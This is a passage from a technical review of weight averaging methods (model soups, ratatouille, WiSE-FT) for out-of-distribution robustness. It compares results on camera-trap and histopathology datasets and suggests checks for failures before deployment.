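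| Soup, greedy | 97.4 | 95.1 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 90.6 | 95.1 |
| Ratatouille, greedy | 97.5 | 95.3 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 90.8 | 95.4 |

The barrier on histopathology appeared when one of the models had first been trained on RxRx1, which fits the task-distance rule. Averaging does not fail on histopathology in general.

However, the table has no row for a single model, so the gain from averaging itself is unknown. The 70.3 per cent reported by Koh's group is not a fair comparison because their network was not pre-trained and was trained on data from only three hospitals. Ratatouille beat the corresponding soup in nine of ten comparisons and tied in the other, but its average lead was only 0.3 points, and the paper gives no standard deviations for these results.

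Greedy selection helped at every hospital and removed about 14 per cent of the uniform soup's errors, whereas it made ratatouille worse on camera traps. Some of the runs were probably poor or incompatible, and accuracy on the familiar hospitals was enough to identify them.

### Mixing in the pre-trained weights

WiSE-FT, which averages a fine-tuned model's weights with its starting weights, provides independent evidence that averaging can help on distant tasks. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* tested a large CLIP model on iWildCam. Its macro F1 at new cameras was 15.5 before fine-tuning and 39.9 after. Averaging the two models' weights gave 46.1, well above 27.7, the mean of their separate scores. Averaging also raised the score at familiar cameras, from 52.1 to 55.8. On satellite photographs, another distant task, it raised accuracy in the worst region from 46.0 to 49.5 per cent.

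*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, by Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, covers more pre-trained models. Besides CLIP, it tests MSN and DINO, two vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet without labels. For these two, interpolation started from a linear-probed model. The table combines results from both papers and gives scores on unseen cameras or hospitals after fine-tuning on the full training set. The MSN and DINO scores are calculated from the differences that Singh's group report.

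| Test data | Pre-trained model | Fine-tuned model | Average with its start (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | CLIP, large | 39.9 | 46.1 |
| iWildCam | MSN | 39.8 | 34.1 |
| iWildCam | DINO | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| Camelyon17 | CLIP, medium | 94.3 | 70.6 |
| Camelyon17 | MSN | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Camelyon17 | DINO | 90.4 | 92.0 |

Averaging weights helped CLIP on camera-trap images but badly hurt it on tissue slides. It hurt the two ImageNet models on camera-trap images and helped them on tissue slides, so its effect on each kind of image depends on the model.

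The quality of the starting model explains the results on Camelyon17. CLIP without fine-tuning scored 51.6 per cent at telling tumour from normal tissue, about the same as guessing, so averaging with it added no useful knowledge of the task. MSN's features suited the task much better. A classifier trained on frozen MSN features, with only 1,500 images per class, scored 79.1 per cent at the new hospital, compared with 80.1 per cent for full fine-tuning on all the data without a linear probe.

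This explanation does not work for iWildCam. CLIP's starting score of 15.5 was low, though well above chance for 182 classes. MSN's frozen features reached 23.5 with a fifth of the training data, yet mixing hurt MSN and helped CLIP. CLIP's more varied pre-training may have given it knowledge that complements fine-tuning, or the difference may come from model size, since the CLIP network in this comparison was much larger.

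Singh and colleagues conclude that WiSE-FT with CLIP is the only method they tested that significantly improves robustness on ImageNet, iWildCam and Camelyon17. They tried α = 0, 0.5 and 1, and chose the value with the best ID validation accuracy. For Camelyon17 this was 1, which is the fine-tuned model with no pre-trained weights mixed in, so that result is not evidence about averaging.

### Small training sets

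Singh's group also compared greedy soups of up to nine models with WiSE-FT and with linear probing followed by fine-tuning, using training sets of several sizes. The table shows the medium CLIP model's scores at new cameras and hospitals, averaged over two runs. It leaves out WiSE-FT on Camelyon17, where no averaging took place.

| Training images (iWildCam / Camelyon17) | iWildCam, one model | iWildCam, soup | iWildCam, WiSE-FT | Camelyon17, one model | Camelyon17, soup |
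|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,370 / 3,000 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 22.9 | 80.8 | 76.2 |
| 12,973 / 15,000 | 23.9 | 22.7 | 31.6 | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| 25,931 / 30,000 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 35.4 | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| full training set | 33.9 | 35.1 | 44.9 | 87.7 | 89.6 |

On iWildCam, the soup did worse than the single model at the three smaller training set sizes and better with the full training set. On Camelyon17, it did worse at the smallest size and better at the others. The comparison at that smallest size is unreliable because the single model's standard deviation was 6.6 points.

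These differences do not isolate the effect of averaging. The soup's members used random hyperparameters and often strong image augmentation, while the single model's settings came from a separate search. With the full training set, the soup was less accurate than the single model on familiar cameras (42.4 compared with 49.9) and familiar hospitals (95.2 per cent compared with 99.2). Since greedy selection protects accuracy on familiar data, the soup's members were probably weaker than the single model. Even so, the soup did slightly better on new cameras and hospitals.

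Singh's group found that the greedy soup did much better than the uniform one on iWildCam at every training set size, so the choice of members matters there too. Wortsman and colleagues report that soups of a larger CLIP model improved accuracy on iWildCam and satellite photographs, but they used the full datasets and a wide hyperparameter search, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Soups can help on camera traps, but the evidence that they help with little training data is weak.

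### Medical soups and closer pre-training

Other medical results are also mixed. *FissionFusion* (2024) reports that ordinary soups perform below their potential on medical images. Its method groups models by hyperparameters and averages them in stages. It produces the models with little compute by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. The method outperformed ordinary soups by about 6 per cent on photographs of skin lesions and on chest X-rays, and also outperformed them on OOD data.

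This is evidence that one can improve on ordinary soups, not that they are worse than single models. Grouping alone cannot explain the gain, because taking a plain mean at every stage with equal-sized groups gives exactly the uniform soup. The improvement must come from selection, unequal weights or the models themselves. Selecting within a group of models with similar hyperparameters may help because similar models are more likely to be compatible.

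*The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) studies a harder case, in which each model is trained on only one domain. Five of its nine test datasets are medical, and these include 281,142 tissue patches. Its method adapts the merge to the unseen domain, whereas a soup uses the same weights for every domain. Adapting the merge could help when the best mixture varies between domains, as the best mixture for WiSE-FT did.

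Pre-training on images closer to the target should help in theory. A network pre-trained on tissue slides would make Camelyon17 a nearby task, so under the task-distance rule even a model first trained on RxRx1 should remain connected to the others. The starting model would also encode some information about tumours, which CLIP did not. *Benchmarking Data-Free Continual Model Merging for Whole-Slide Image Survival Analysis* (2026) describes pathology models as strong starting points for predicting patients' survival from slides. It studies merging models as new tasks arrive, which is a different problem from averaging runs to handle a new hospital.

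There seems to be no published study that fine-tunes a wildlife or pathology model several times, averages the runs and compares the result with a single run on unseen cameras or hospitals. The closest is the iWildCam experiment by Ramé's group, which shows that training on related images first can improve the final average. But better pre-training may also improve the single model, leaving fewer errors for averaging to correct, as seems to have happened with the largest models on ImageNet.

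### Finding a failure before deployment

The easiest check is to plot accuracy along the line between models on ID validation data. Ramé and colleagues found that models first tuned on RxRx1 sometimes had a barrier even on ID data, so this check can catch some incompatible models without any data from the new domain, but it misses others. For CLIP on Camelyon17, the midpoint scored 75.7 per cent on familiar hospitals, slightly above the blended accuracy of 75.0, and so passed the strict test. At the new hospital it scored 70.6, below the blended accuracy of 72.9. Comparing the midpoint with the better of the two models would have revealed the problem, because the fine-tuned model scored 99.5 per cent on familiar hospitals.

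In-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy particularly poorly on Camelyon17. Singh and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. When the odds of a correct answer at hospitals seen in training rise tenfold, the predicted odds at the new hospital only about double. On iWildCam, the same rise in ID odds increases the predicted OOD odds about sevenfold. Models also scatter about twice as widely around the curve on Camelyon17 as on iWildCam.

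Holding out one of the training domains is a more direct test because it imitates moving to an unfamiliar source, but one held-out domain is not enough. On TerraIncognita, averaging looked excellent at L43 and harmful at L100. On VLCS, tests on the other three domains would all have favoured averaging and would not have revealed the problem on LabelMe. iWildCam has 243 training cameras, so an engineer can hold out several dozen and see how much the gain varies.

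It helps to compare the weight average on the held-out domains with a single model and with a prediction ensemble of the same runs. If the ensemble beats the single model but the weight average does not, the weights are probably incompatible, as on LabelMe. A better shared classifier, milder hyperparameters or fewer models may then help. If neither beats the single model, the runs probably share their errors, and averaging more of them will not help. An engineer can detect a harmful auxiliary task by comparing runs that start from a model fine-tuned on that task with runs that start directly from the pre-trained model.

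Part of this comparison needs no labels. An engineer can run the weight average and the ensemble on unlabelled images from the new camera or hospital and count how often their predictions differ. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the weight average no longer behaves like an ensemble there. Agreement would not prove the predictions right, since both may have inherited the same shortcut.
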